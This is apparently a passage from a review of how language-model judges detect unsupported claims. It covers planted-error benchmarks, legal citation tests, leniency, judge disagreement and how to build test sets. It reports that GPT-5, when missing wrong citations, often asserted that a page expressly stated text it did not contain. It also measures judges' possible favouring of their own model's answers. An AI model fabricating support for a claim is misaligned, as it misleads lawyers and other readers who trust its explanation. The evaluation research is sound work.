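Each of their 198 items has a cited passage, a claim the passage supports, and a slightly stronger claim it does not support. One passage reports that men may have been more susceptible to a historical plague, and the stronger claim drops the "may". In another, one Ebola patient infects 1.5 to 2.0 people, and the stronger claim gives the figure as 2.0. Two research assistants independently reviewed every item before a final adjudication. The judge scored each claim in a separate request, and the researchers counted a failure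 whenever the stronger claim scored at least as high as the supported one.

When asked an ordinary question about whether the passage supported the claim, the judges failed on 47.2% of the pairs. Counting the words that a claim shares with its passage failed on only 32.8%. But that comparison favors word counting, because the judges could choose from only three scores and a tie counts as a failure. The average gap between the two claims' scores was five times as large for the judges as for word counting.

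Asking the judges whether the passage justified the claim at its full strength reduced failures to 24.5%. A version of this prompt that did not list the kinds of overstatement did just as well, and a version with irrelevant criteria did slightly worse than the ordinary question. The judges could evidently notice many overstatements that they accepted when asked only about support.

These failure rates are upper limits on the miss rates, because a judge also fails by rejecting both claims. The stricter prompt allowed only two scores, so in the other 75.5% of pairs the judge passed the supported claim and flagged the stronger one. It therefore caught at least 75.5% of the stronger claims and wrongly flagged at most 24.5% of the supported ones. With the ordinary question, the judges gave the stronger claim less than full support in at least 53% of pairs.

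Those figures are far better than the sensitivity of 0.319 that Chen and colleagues found. Part of the improvement probably comes from better models and part from the items, which the researchers chose because the passage clearly separated supported claims from unsupported ones. The prompt must matter too, since changing it roughly halved the failures of the same judges on the same pairs. Without knowing what Chen and colleagues asked their judges, we cannot tell how much of the low sensitivity is due to the models.

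### Real cases, wrong pages

Changing only the citation can also leave a claim unsupported. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, planted such errors in American legal texts. The judge received a paragraph with one citation marked, together with the text of the cited page, or the whole opinion if the citation gave no page. It had to decide whether the cited text supported the claim and give a reason.

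Verma made three kinds of error. The easiest to spot cites an unrelated case in place of the original. The second cites a case that the same document had cited earlier. The hardest to spot keeps the original case and changes only the page number. The court opinions allowed all three kinds, but the legal briefs did not come with the earlier paragraphs needed for the second. The table gives results for 7 of the 14 model configurations.

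| Judge | Unrelated case (opinions) | Case cited earlier (opinions) | Wrong page (opinions) | False alarms (opinions) | Wrong page (briefs) | False alarms (briefs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 87.5% | 55.5% | 11.6% | 77.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.6% | 90.2% | 48.5% | 15.6% | 64.0% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
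| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.8% | 93.0% | 44.3% | 7.7% | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |

Every judge caught nearly all the unrelated cases, but on court opinions none caught more than 61% of the wrong pages. GPT-4o caught the most, but it also flagged a third of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught the fewest and almost never flagged a valid citation. In the coin-flip model of leniency, $P_c$ is 0.26 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for Opus, so Opus was slightly better at telling wrong pages from valid citations. It was also much more lenient when it could not tell. Extended reasoning helped GPT-5.4 on both counts.

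When GPT-5 failed to catch a wrong page, it claimed about two-thirds of the time that the page expressly stated something it did not contain. In one example, a paragraph quotes a securities ruling as saying that statements "must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which is about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and presented a sentence about context as though it were on page 371. A lawyer who read only the explanation would have had little reason to doubt it.

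Verma attributes these errors to topical overlap, arguing that the judge stops checking because the wrong page comes from the same dispute and often concerns the same doctrine. Memory may also play a role. For a citation to the Supreme Court's *Chenery* decision, GPT-5 quoted the phrase "in any particular manner or with artistic refinement", which appears in the decision but not on the page GPT-5 received. The model could have learned the phrase in training or copied it from the paragraph under review. Repeating the test with opinions too recent to be in its training data would help separate the effects of overlap and memory.

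### How far to trust the planted labels

Changing a citation's page number does not always make the claim unsupported, since a neighbouring page may make the same point. Three legal analysts each labelled 23 citations from the opinions and 23 from the briefs. On average, they agreed with the expected label 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. One analyst agreed only 77% of the time for opinions and 70% for briefs.

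Some of the judges' apparent misses may therefore be correct verdicts. Suppose that 12% of the wrong pages in court opinions supported the claim, and that GPT-5 flagged those at its usual false-alarm rate. Its catch rate on the genuine errors would then be about 61% instead of 55.5%. With a more generous share of 30%, the catch rate would be about 74%, and GPT-5 would still miss about a quarter of the errors.

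The check is a weak basis for any correction, though, because it covered valid citations as well as planted errors, and the analysts had the whole cited opinion while the judge had only the page. The sample from the briefs also apparently contained few wrong pages. The quotations are more reassuring. Most of the wrong-page items quote the cited case word for word, and in 92% of GPT-5's misses on those items, the quoted words were nowhere on the page, so these were real misses whatever the analysts thought.

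### Catching more errors by flagging more of everything

Verma also tried a stricter prompt that instructed the judges to look for quoted words on the page, assess the page rather than the whole case, and never claim that a page "expressly states" something without finding it there. The share of wrong pages the judges caught rose by 10 to 28 percentage points for court opinions and by 7 to 36 for briefs, while false alarms rose by 1 to 25 points across the two. Verma concludes that the prompt made the judges more suspicious but no better at telling wrong pages from correct ones.

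Verma's description is too pessimistic for most of the models. The catch rate rose by more than the false-alarm rate for 13 of the 14 configurations on court opinions, and for 11 on briefs. On briefs, Claude Opus 4.6 went from catching 54.0% of wrong pages to 77.3%, while its false-alarm rate rose only from 5.4% to 7.1%. The description does fit Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false-alarm rate rose by more than its catch rate on both opinions and briefs. The comparison is imperfect because the false-alarm rate also covers valid citations without a page number, for which the judge had the whole opinion.

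In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) give a clearer example of a high catch rate that misleads. They replaced one step in each of 450 correct mathematical solutions with a plausible step that did not follow from the earlier ones. They also ran each judge on the original step to measure false alarms. The experiment tests judges on reasoning steps and uses no source document.

| Judge | Faulty steps caught | Correct steps flagged | Balanced accuracy |
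|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 0.83 |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 0.91 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 0.86 |

DeepSeek caught the most faulty steps but was the worst of the three judges overall. In 1,000 steps of which 50 were faulty, it would catch 47 of the faulty steps and wrongly flag 281 correct ones, while o4-mini would catch 46 and wrongly flag 99. A study that reported only the number of faulty steps caught would have ranked DeepSeek first.

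### Which planted errors judges catch

Judges catch an error most reliably when it adds something that clearly doesn't belong with the source, such as an unrelated case. In the mathematical solutions, o4-mini caught 93% to 95% of the errors that changed only a number or an operator, compared with 81% of the 37 looser rewordings. The difference is uncertain because there were so few rewordings, but it fits a wider pattern in which the errors o4-mini missed had fewer mathematical symbols and more ordinary prose.

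Missing qualifications are harder for judges to detect. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on choosing between a sound answer and one with a planted error, without a source, so they had to rely on what they knew. Most scored over 90% on most kinds of error. On a harder set, whose construction did not depend on the judges' mistakes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the sound answer in 81% of pairs with a fabricated fact, but in only 37% of pairs where the faulty answer left out a needed qualification. Guessing would give 50%. The best judge on omissions, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 57%. With 30 omission pairs, neither omission score is clearly different from guessing.

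Overstatement looked much easier to detect in the same study. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose correctly in 96% of pairs with an exaggerated claim, even though the set contained only pairs that at least one judge had got wrong. The same model reacted to only 56% of the overstatements in the study by Chen and colleagues. The exaggerations in these pairs may have been cruder, but the format probably helped too. A judge choosing between two answers can see the more careful version beside the exaggerated one and cannot call them equal, while a judge checking a single claim against a source has to work out the careful version for itself.

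Strong judges can also catch errors that take some inference to detect. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did so with the replaced internet standards in the test by Shah and colleagues, though they may have used a shortcut. A new standard usually repeats much of the abstract of the one it replaces, while a standard that only updates an older one does not. All the updates that the judges wrongly flagged as replacements had almost the same title as the older document. The judges seem to have taken similarity as a sign of replacement, which was usually correct in this collection but might not be in another.

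Judges most often miss errors that keep the topic and most of the wording of the source, such as a dropped "may", an added "substantially", a missing qualification, or the wrong page of the right case. A single catch rate can hide this because it depends on which errors the researchers planted. On court opinions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would catch 94% of planted errors if nine used an unrelated case for every one that used the wrong page, and 50% if that ratio were reversed.

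## Judges compared with human labels and with one another on real answers

Answers from ordinary use contain the mistakes models actually make, so they show how a judge will do in practice better than planted errors do. But nobody knows in advance which claims in these answers are unsupported, so researchers either have people label the claims or give the same answers to several judges and see where the verdicts differ.

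### Choosing between a refusal and a made-up answer

Xu and colleagues built a benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench, from their criteria for comparing answers, which rank correct refusals first and faithfulness second. It has 2,000 pairs of answers, about 250 for each of eight situations. A judge compares each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and gets credit only if it picks the better answer both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

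The best of the 20 judges, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3% overall, but its scores varied widely by situation. When two answers to a question differed in faithfulness, o1 picked the faithful one in 84.4% of pairs. When the source did not contain the answer, it chose the reply that said so over a made-up answer in only 48.4% of pairs.

| Judge | Source has the answer: rejects the refusal | Source lacks the answer: picks the refusal | Faithfulness, questions | Faithfulness, summaries |
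|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.0% | 48.4% | 84.4% | 59.2% |
| o3-mini | 95.2% | 34.4% | 76.4% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0% | 52.0% | 72.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 52.0% | 68.0% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 22.8% | 45.6% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.6% | 48.0% | 58.0% | 48.4% |
| SFRJudge 70B (Llama 3.1 70B trained to judge) | 87.6% | 32.4% | 60.8% | 54.8% |

Answer order does not explain o1's low score. When the correct refusal came second, o1 picked it in 54.0% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing on a single order. Length does not explain it either, since the refusals averaged 64 tokens and the made-up answers 63.

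Xu and colleagues suggest that judges prefer an answer with substance to one without, which earlier researchers called concreteness bias. Training a model to judge seems to strengthen this bias. Llama 3.1 8B picked the correct refusal in 43.2% of pairs, while two judges built from it did so in 22.0% and 26.4%. When the source did contain the answer, those judges correctly rejected the refusal in 70.8% and 74.4% of pairs, compared with 28.0% for Llama. Xu and colleagues suspect that the training data for judges contain few correct refusals.

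A prompt can reverse the preference without improving the judgment. When the researchers told Selene, one of those two 8B judges, to consider only whether a refusal was valid, its score rose from 26.4% to 88.4% in cases where refusing was right and fell from 74.4% to 8.4% in cases where refusing was wrong. The same prompt barely changed o1's scores.

Some of these errors may instead occur because judges rely on facts memorized in training. One question asks how many feet lower New Hampshire's largest lake is than Lake Kanasatka, and the source gives no elevations. The made-up answer states this, then gives approximate elevations of 504 and 510 feet, for a difference of 6 feet. A judge might choose this answer because it favors any answer over none, or because the figures match what it memorized in training, as with the claim that Harrison grew up in Liverpool. The benchmark does not label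 which made-up answers are true, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

Many of these pairs are also partly artificial. For questions the source could not answer, a language model wrote both replies and was told not to decline when writing the made-up one. The faithfulness pairs for questions include both human-annotated answers and errors that a model was told to insert. Only the faithfulness pairs for summaries come entirely from human annotation, and o1 scored 59.2% on them. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, though the summaries also had sources about four times as long.

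### Newer judges

The judges in that study date from 2025 or earlier. In September 2026, *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* tested 15 small open models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on the same benchmark. The researchers counted the answer to which a model assigned the higher probability as its choice, instead of asking it for a verdict. With two answers to choose from, guessing gives 50%.

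The models favoured the correct refusal in only 20% to 36% of pairs when the source lacked the answer, but favoured the real answer in 74% to 93% when the source had it. These models were not asked to judge anything, so the result is closer to evidence about familiarity than about judgment. Models apparently assign a higher probability to a specific answer than to an explanation of why there is none.

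Training on pairs of good and bad answers raised Ministral 8B's score from 30% to 78% where refusing was right and from 74% to 93% where answering was right, so it did not simply become biased toward refusals. But it may have learned something about the datasets, because most of its training pairs came from the same benchmark, in which the answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources. The test also had only about 50 pairs of each kind.

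A different test provides better evidence for recent frontier models. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) changed one fact in a set of retrieved passages and had models answer questions from the altered text. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then checked the answers against the original passages. In one case, the researchers changed a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games to 35%, and a model reported 35%. Although the error was planted, a model wrote the answer containing it in the normal way.

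The judges caught between 78% and 91% of the answers that had adopted the false fact, depending on which model judged and which had answered. They caught only 67% when an answer gave both the true and the false version. Because all three judges assessed every answer, the researchers could also test whether a judge is more lenient toward its own model. A judge was only 0.5 percentage points less likely than the other two to catch an error in its own model's answers, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points less likely to 1.7 points more likely.

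These judges reject many claims that sound plausible. But every false fact in the test contradicted the passages, and contradictions are easier to find than missing support. The test therefore gives little evidence of how the judges handle claims that the source neither states nor denies, or how they choose between a made-up answer and an honest refusal.

### One set of answers, five unsupported rates

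Judges also differ in how lenient they are. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, gave five judges the same set of cited sentences, which four open models had written in answer to questions about scientific literature. The share called unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the judge.

They had also tested each judge on 208 claims from SciFact, a dataset in which people labelled whether a scientific abstract supports a claim. Converted to the rates used here, the results are:

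| Judge | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 54% | 10% | 0.72 |
| OpenScholar's citation checker | 92% | 50% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 54% | 0.69 |
| RAGAS | 96% | 70% | 0.63 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 97% | 75% | 0.61 |

RAGAS is a widely used scoring tool for retrieval systems. AttrScore, a small model trained to check attribution, missed nearly half of the unsupported claims. DeBERTa-NLI, a smaller model trained to decide whether one text implies another, missed almost none but rejected three-quarters of the supported claims. Four of the five judges were too strict on this dataset, including GPT-4o, which appears elsewhere as a lenient judge.

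The judges differed much less in how well they ranked the claims. Three of them give a score $s$ for how likely a claim is to be supported, and ranking ability is the chance that a supported claim outscores an unsupported one:

$$\text{AUC} = \Pr\big[s(\text{supported}) > s(\text{unsupported})\big]$$

The AUC was 0.88 for AttrScore, 0.87 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for DeBERTa-NLI, with overlapping margins of error; random scores would give 0.5. When the researchers adjusted the cut-offs to give all three judges the same catch rate, the judges also flagged similar numbers of supported claims.

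Two judges can rank claims similarly and still give very different verdicts, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose both judges pass every claim that scores above 0.5, and the second judge's scores are the cubes of the first's. Both put the claims in the same order, so they have the same AUC. But the second judge is much stricter. It gives 0.34 to a claim that the first scores at 0.7, and it passes only claims that the first scores above 0.79.

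This shows a limit of the coin-flip model of leniency, in which leniency has no effect on a judge's balanced accuracy. When a judge applies a cut-off to a score, a very high or very low cut-off pulls balanced accuracy towards 0.5. DeBERTa-NLI's $P_c$ on SciFact is 0.22 and AttrScore's is 0.43, although the two rank claims about equally well. A low $P_c$ can therefore result from either a badly placed cut-off or a weak judge.

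### What the judges disagreed about

Goo and colleagues attribute much of the rise from 3% to 18% to strict judges rejecting supported claims. This is plausible, but the judges' error rates on SciFact can't be used to estimate how much of the rise it explains. On a sample of 300 of the models' sentences, the reported shares work out to 13 flags from AttrScore, 20 from GPT-4o and 53 from DeBERTa-NLI. If DeBERTa-NLI had rejected supported sentences as often as it did on SciFact, it would have flagged well over half of the sample instead of 18%. These sentences were evidently much easier to match to their sources. Nobody labelled them, so it is unknown how many of the 53 flags were wrong.

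The judges mostly agreed on which sentences were supported, with agreement scores of 0.90 to 0.96, but their agreement on which sentences to flag was only 0.27 to 0.30. The flag score is twice the number of sentences that both judges flagged, divided by the total number of flags from the two judges. When judges pass nearly every sentence, some of their agreement on supported sentences is due to chance, so agreement on flags is more informative.

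Different cut-offs explain some of the disagreement. DeBERTa-NLI flagged 9 of AttrScore's 13 sentences, and the score is low mainly because it flagged 44 others as well. Even if it had flagged all 13, the score would have been only 0.39. AttrScore and GPT-4o are another matter. They flagged similar numbers, 13 and 20, so the score could have reached 0.79, but they had only five sentences in common. Those two judges were suspicious of different sentences, and no change of cut-off would bring their flags fully into line. (With so few flags the estimate is rough, and its 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 0.50.)

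Two judges can mark nearly the same share of claims as supported while disagreeing on about a quarter of the individual claims. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026), two small trained checkers, DeBERTa-NLI and HHEM, scored 9,226 cited claims written by a small model. DeBERTa-NLI marked 51% of them as supported and HHEM marked 52%, but they gave the same verdict on only 74.9%. The overall rates were close because the disagreements ran about equally in both directions. A developer could therefore get a similar overall rate from either judge, but the choice of judge would substantially change which claims were flagged for removal.

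Larger judges disagree in the same place. For the legal study of refusals, four language models labelled the same answers. They agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer attempted the question or declined it (99.9%). On whether an attempted answer was faithful to the passages, pairs of judges agreed 84.3% of the time, when chance alone would give 74.7% because most answers got the top label. Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa express agreement as the share of the possible improvement over chance, here

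$$\kappa = \frac{0.843 - 0.747}{1 - 0.747} \approx 0.38$$

Kappa was 0.77 for whether the answer was legally correct. These judges therefore recognised refusals easily, and were more consistent about legal correctness than about what the passages supported.

The unsupported rate also depends on how much of the source the judge reads. Goo and colleagues warn that cutting off each cited passage after a fixed length inflates the rate severalfold, because the supporting sentence may come later. For the smaller judges, they slid a window along the whole passage instead. To interpret the rate, readers need to know how a study handled long passages as well as which judge it used.

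### When the choice of judge decides the comparison

Developers often care less about the exact rate than about which of two models is better, and a small study from November 2026 shows that a judge's leniency can affect two models unequally. For *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) wrote 30 cases in which a user asks three things at once and the reference material covers all or only some of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered each case five times. A judge then marked every part of every answer, with a separate verdict for a part that answers from the material but adds an unsupported claim.

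Mohammadi scored the same answers with two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5:

| | Haiku as judge | Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Covered parts with an added claim: Haiku's answers | 25% | 56% |
| Covered parts with an added claim: Llama's answers | 26% | 41% |
| Parts handled correctly: Haiku's answers | 54% | 30% |
| Parts handled correctly: Llama's answers | 44% | 32% |

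According to the first judge, Haiku handled 10 percentage points more of the parts correctly than Llama (95% interval: 1 to 19 points more). According to the second, it handled 2 points fewer (95% interval: 11 fewer to 8 more). Even with the first judge, Haiku's lead was barely distinguishable from zero.

Some of Haiku's lead may have come from self-preference, because the Haiku judge was marking its own model's answers, and switching to Sonnet as the judge raised the number of added claims more for those answers. But Sonnet also found many more added claims in Llama's answers, which suggests that the Haiku judge was lenient in general. The two explanations are hard to separate here because the models write differently.

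The hand labels give only weak support for the conclusion that the stronger judge was right. Mohammadi labelled 30 parts without seeing the judges' verdicts, and agreed with Haiku on 20 and with Sonnet on 22. Those parts came from runs in which the models were told to answer only from the material, and added claims were rarer in those runs. Nobody has checked by hand the answers on which the lead disappeared, so Sonnet may be catching real additions, flagging harmless paraphrases, or both.

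The disputed additions were often small. One answer gave 6.5 as the test score needed, when the source said only that "most" programmes required it. Another gave an unqualified "No", when the source said only that many job sites prohibit bots. Judges missed the same kinds of overstatement in the planted-error experiments, but nobody had altered these answers.

Large differences between systems are more likely than small ones to remain when the judge changes. Chaganti found that, with the right sources, showing a model 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400 raised the share of supported claims from 37% to 58% with one judge and from 42% to 65% with the other. Moving the first judge's cut-off anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 changed the scores by up to 23 points but never removed the improvement. The judges differed on a much smaller comparison, between claims citing the right papers and claims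 citing whatever a search had found. The first judge scored the two groups as equally well supported, while the second scored them 4 points apart.

### Public leaderboards

Public rankings of models also depend on such judges. Google's FACTS Grounding gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a human-written request about it, and asks for a long answer that uses only the document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 1,719 prompts. An answer counts as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support. Three judges decide separately, and a model's score is the share of its answers that each judge passes, averaged across the three. Answers too vague to meet the request fail, because otherwise a model could score well by saying almost nothing.

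The researchers chose a prompt for each judge by comparing seven on about 400 answers that people had labelled. With the chosen prompts, the judges performed as follows:

| Judge | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 11% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 17% |

All three judges missed a large share of the ungrounded answers. If 85% of a model's answers were grounded, these rates imply that Gemini would pass 89% of all its answers, Claude 82% and GPT-4o 75%. The average, 82%, is close to the true figure because the ungrounded answers the judges pass partly offset the grounded ones they fail. But the average would understate differences between models. A second model with 95% of its answers grounded would average about 87%, so its ten-point lead would shrink to between four and five points.

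The prompts that the researchers rejected are just as informative, because they show how far one judge's leniency can move on the same answers. These are four of the seven results for GPT-4o:

| Prompt | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Template from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers | 2% | 1% |
| One verdict on the whole response | 6% | 1% |
| JSON (a structured format) | 68% | 17% |
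| JSON with a double-check | 82% | 39% |

With the SimpleQA template, GPT-4o passed all but one of the ungrounded answers, but its plain accuracy was still 84% because most answers were grounded. With the double-check, it caught most of the ungrounded answers, but its accuracy fell to 64%. Anyone choosing a prompt by plain accuracy would therefore have picked the SimpleQA template, even though the judge almost never caught an ungrounded answer with it. The researchers instead used a measure that gives grounded and ungrounded answers equal weight.

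None of these rates describes the current leaderboard. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), the second version of the benchmark, from December 2025, gives models the same prompts as the first but uses newer judges. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST, also uses human assessors. In its 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, they marked whether cited passages gave full, partial or no support to the sentences that cited them. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compares their labels with GPT-4o's on 45 submissions and 36 topics. The labels matched exactly 56% of the time when people worked from scratch, and 72% when they edited GPT-4o's labels. The 72% figure is a poor measure of GPT-4o's accuracy, since people may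 leave a suggested label unchanged when they are in doubt.

### When the human label is wrong

In the same TREC study, an independent person who reviewed disagreements sided with GPT-4o more often than with the original assessor. Wherever this section compares judges with human labels, some of the judges' apparent errors may therefore be errors by the human labelers.

Labelling mistakes distort catch rates especially badly because unsupported claims are usually rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and annotators find all 100 but also wrongly mark 27 (3%) of the 900 supported claims. A perfect judge would flag only 100 of the 127 claims labelled unsupported, so its measured catch rate would be 79% and it would look lenient. If annotators instead overlook unsupported claims, a judge that finds them will seem to raise false alarms.

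Labelling mistakes are common enough to matter. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found that about 16% of the examples it examined from 14 fact-checking datasets were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, enough to affect the ranking of models substantially. Mohammadi, who did the labelling in his own study, disagreed with the judge on 22 parts over the two rounds that used the verdict for added claims. After rereading them, he attributed 10 to his own mistakes and 6 to the judge's, and considered the other 6 borderline. He knew that the judge had disagreed, which may have made him more willing to concede, but he had still misapplied rules he wrote himself.

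The high apparent false-alarm rate in Selvam and Ghosh's study may be mostly due to their labels. They labelled an answer clean if it avoided the false fact they had planted, and the judges flagged 19% of these answers. A reviewer examined 25 of the flags and found no genuine false alarms. In 22 cases the judge had found a different error. For example, one answer avoided the planted claim about the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) but credited recent SEC changes with an effect of lease-accounting rules. According to the source, those rules came from another body.

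The labels recorded whether an answer repeated one particular error, but the judges were asked to report any error. A single reader reviewed a deliberately uneven sample, so the review cannot rule out false alarms. It also found mistakes that had made the judges look too lenient, and only six of the nine apparent misses were real.

Scoring tools can also mislabel answers. Mohammadi tried RAGAS on 20 answers he had labelled by hand, and it marked down all of them, including the five he considered clean. RAGAS counts anything the material does not state as unsupported, even advice or the sentence "I don't have that information". A developer who used such a score to train or select models would penalise the honest refusals that ContextualJudgeBench is meant to reward.

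Label errors matter most for small differences between judges and for claims that a source partly supports. They cannot explain why GPT-4o's catch rate on the FACTS answers went from 2% to 82% when only the prompt changed, because the labels were the same both times. They also cannot explain the spread from 3% to 18% in the study by Goo and colleagues, which used no human labels.

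## How to build a test from claims known to be unsupported

A developer who wants to test a judge needs claims with known correct verdicts, and ordinary answers are a poor place to find them. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which introduces a benchmark called HaluCheck, points out that natural errors are infrequent and unpredictable, vary from model to model, and cost a lot to label. The steps below therefore use planted errors, with this invented passage as the example:

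> [1] In a trial at two clinics in Leeds, 212 adults with frequent migraine took magnesium or a placebo for 12 weeks. The magnesium group had 1.3 fewer headache days a month than the placebo group. Magnesium may therefore reduce headaches in adults with frequent migraine.
>
> [2] Nine people in the magnesium group left the trial because of diarrhoea.

### Choosing sources and supported claims

The sources should be full-length documents of the kind the judge will check in use. In *Mycelium*, a review of benchmarks for detecting hallucinations, Belikova and Rykov (2026) treat a reported score as a property of the detector and the benchmark together. A high score on short news articles is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will do on long contracts. The claims should also come from real answers, because a claim that the test's author copied almost word for word from the source is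 easier to check than most.

Someone must confirm that the source supports each claim before it is altered. Labels from existing datasets are often too coarse for this, because one label may cover a whole summary. For *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries one at a time, could mark a sentence "unclear", and did not see the dataset's labels or any model's verdict.

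### Writing the unsupported claims and their controls

The next step is to write an unsupported claim for each way a claim can fail, and to pair each one with a control, which is a nearly identical claim that the source supports.

| Type of error | Unsupported claim | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The magnesium group had more headache days than the placebo group. | The placebo group had more headache days than the magnesium group. |
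| True but absent fact | Migraine is more common in women than in men. | The same claim, with that fact added to the passage |
| Wrong entity or number | The treatment lasted 48 days. | The treatment lasted 84 days. |
| Widened scope | Magnesium may reduce headaches in anyone with frequent migraine. | Magnesium may reduce headaches in adults who often have migraine. |
| Removed hedge | Magnesium reduces headaches in adults with frequent migraine. | Magnesium possibly reduces headaches in adults with frequent migraine. |
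| Real citation that does not bear on the claim | The trial took place in Leeds [2]. | The trial took place in Leeds [1]. |
| Answer where the source has none | (What was the dose?) 400 mg a day. | (What was the dose?) The passage does not give it. |

A good control is a supported claim that shares whatever in the unsupported claim might trigger a false alarm. Here the passage gives 12 weeks, which supports 84 days but not 48. Neither 84 nor 48 appears in the passage, so a judge that flags every number it cannot find will flag both claims, while a judge that converts weeks into days will flag only the 48. Mohammadi found such false alarms in RAGAS, which counts arithmetic on supplied figures as unsupported.

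Along with the question about the dose, which the source does not answer, the test needs questions that the source does answer, such as how long the treatment lasted. If the reply to one of these is "The passage does not say", the judge should flag it. Without answerable questions, a judge that passes every refusal would score well.

Absent facts also need a false counterpart, such as "Migraine is more common in men than in women", which serves the same purpose as the Manchester claim in the Harrison example. It helps to record whether a claim is true separately from whether the source supports it, as *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) does for descriptions of places.

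Each edit should change only the feature under test. Chen and colleagues told the model writing their edits to keep the length within 10% of the original and avoid phrases such as "this study". Automatic checks then discarded 24% of the pairs, mostly for length. Of the surviving pairs, 45 were meant to turn one observation into a general fact, but in 19 of these, most annotators did not find the edited sentence stronger.

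Controls can be harder to write than errors. When Chen and colleagues asked a model for harmless longer versions of sentences, it added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something the evidence does not state. In 67% of the first batch of 46 pairs, most annotators thought one sentence claimed more than the other. Revising the prompt three times did not solve the problem, but a program that rejected versions containing any of a fixed list of such phrases cut the rate to 11%.

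A control also has to match the error on every feature that a judge could exploit. In Shah and colleagues' test of outdated citations, one control kept the citation but moved the date in the question to before the replacement. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced Qwen 2.5 32B's false alarms on this control from 43 of 48 to 5. Their control for standards that had only been updated was weaker, because it matched titles and dates but not the overlap between abstracts.

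It is safer to have more than one model write the errors. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o for most of theirs, and found that a set written by Claude was up to 40 percentage points harder even when the errors were rated equally subtle, though the ranking of judges mostly stayed the same. Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) built *MAWILE*, a tool for testing judges, and found that changing the generating model shifted the share of damaged answers that judges detected by 7.5 points on average. Catch rates are therefore hard to compare across tests written by different models, but judges that take the same test can be compared with more confidence.

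### Having people confirm the labels

Whoever planted an error already knows the intended answer, so other people should confirm it. They should see the source and the claims, with errors and controls mixed in random order, without being told which claims were altered or any model's verdict.

Chen and colleagues' annotators worked this way. They could also answer "cannot tell", and they had to quote the words that went beyond the evidence, which made disagreements easier to examine. The three annotators all gave different answers on only two of the 478 pairs. At first, the quotation field rejected correct answers when an annotator typed an ordinary hyphen in place of a typographic one, or when the excess was in two separate parts of the sentence.

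The researchers set a minimum annotator agreement of 75% in advance and dropped any type of edit that fell below it. They used raw agreement because kappa can be low even when annotators almost always agree, if nearly every label is the same. Changes of register were one of their clearest categories, with 97.6% agreement, but a rule based on kappa would have dropped that category. Its kappa was only 0.32 because estimated chance agreement was about 96%.

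Some items will remain doubtful. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) notes that annotators of FaithBench, a set of labelled summaries, had low agreement on hallucinations classed as "benign" or "questionable", and that some other labels were wrong. It is better to report such items separately than to score a judge's verdicts on them as right or wrong.

### Varying the wording independently of the support

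To find out whether confident wording sways a judge, write each supported and unsupported claim in both a plain and a confident version:

| | Plain | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The treatment lasted 84 days. | I am certain that the treatment lasted 84 days. |
| Unsupported | The treatment lasted 48 days. | I am certain that the treatment lasted 48 days. |

Adding "I am certain that" to a claim leaves its content unchanged only if the source states the claim flatly. The passage says that magnesium *may* reduce headaches, so adding the phrase to "magnesium reduces headaches" would change the content. For the same reason, Chen and colleagues took added hedges off their list of harmless edits.

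Let $u_p$ and $u_c$ be the shares of plain and confident unsupported claims that the judge flags, and $s_p$ and $s_c$ the same shares for supported claims. Two averages then separate the effect of support from the effect of wording:

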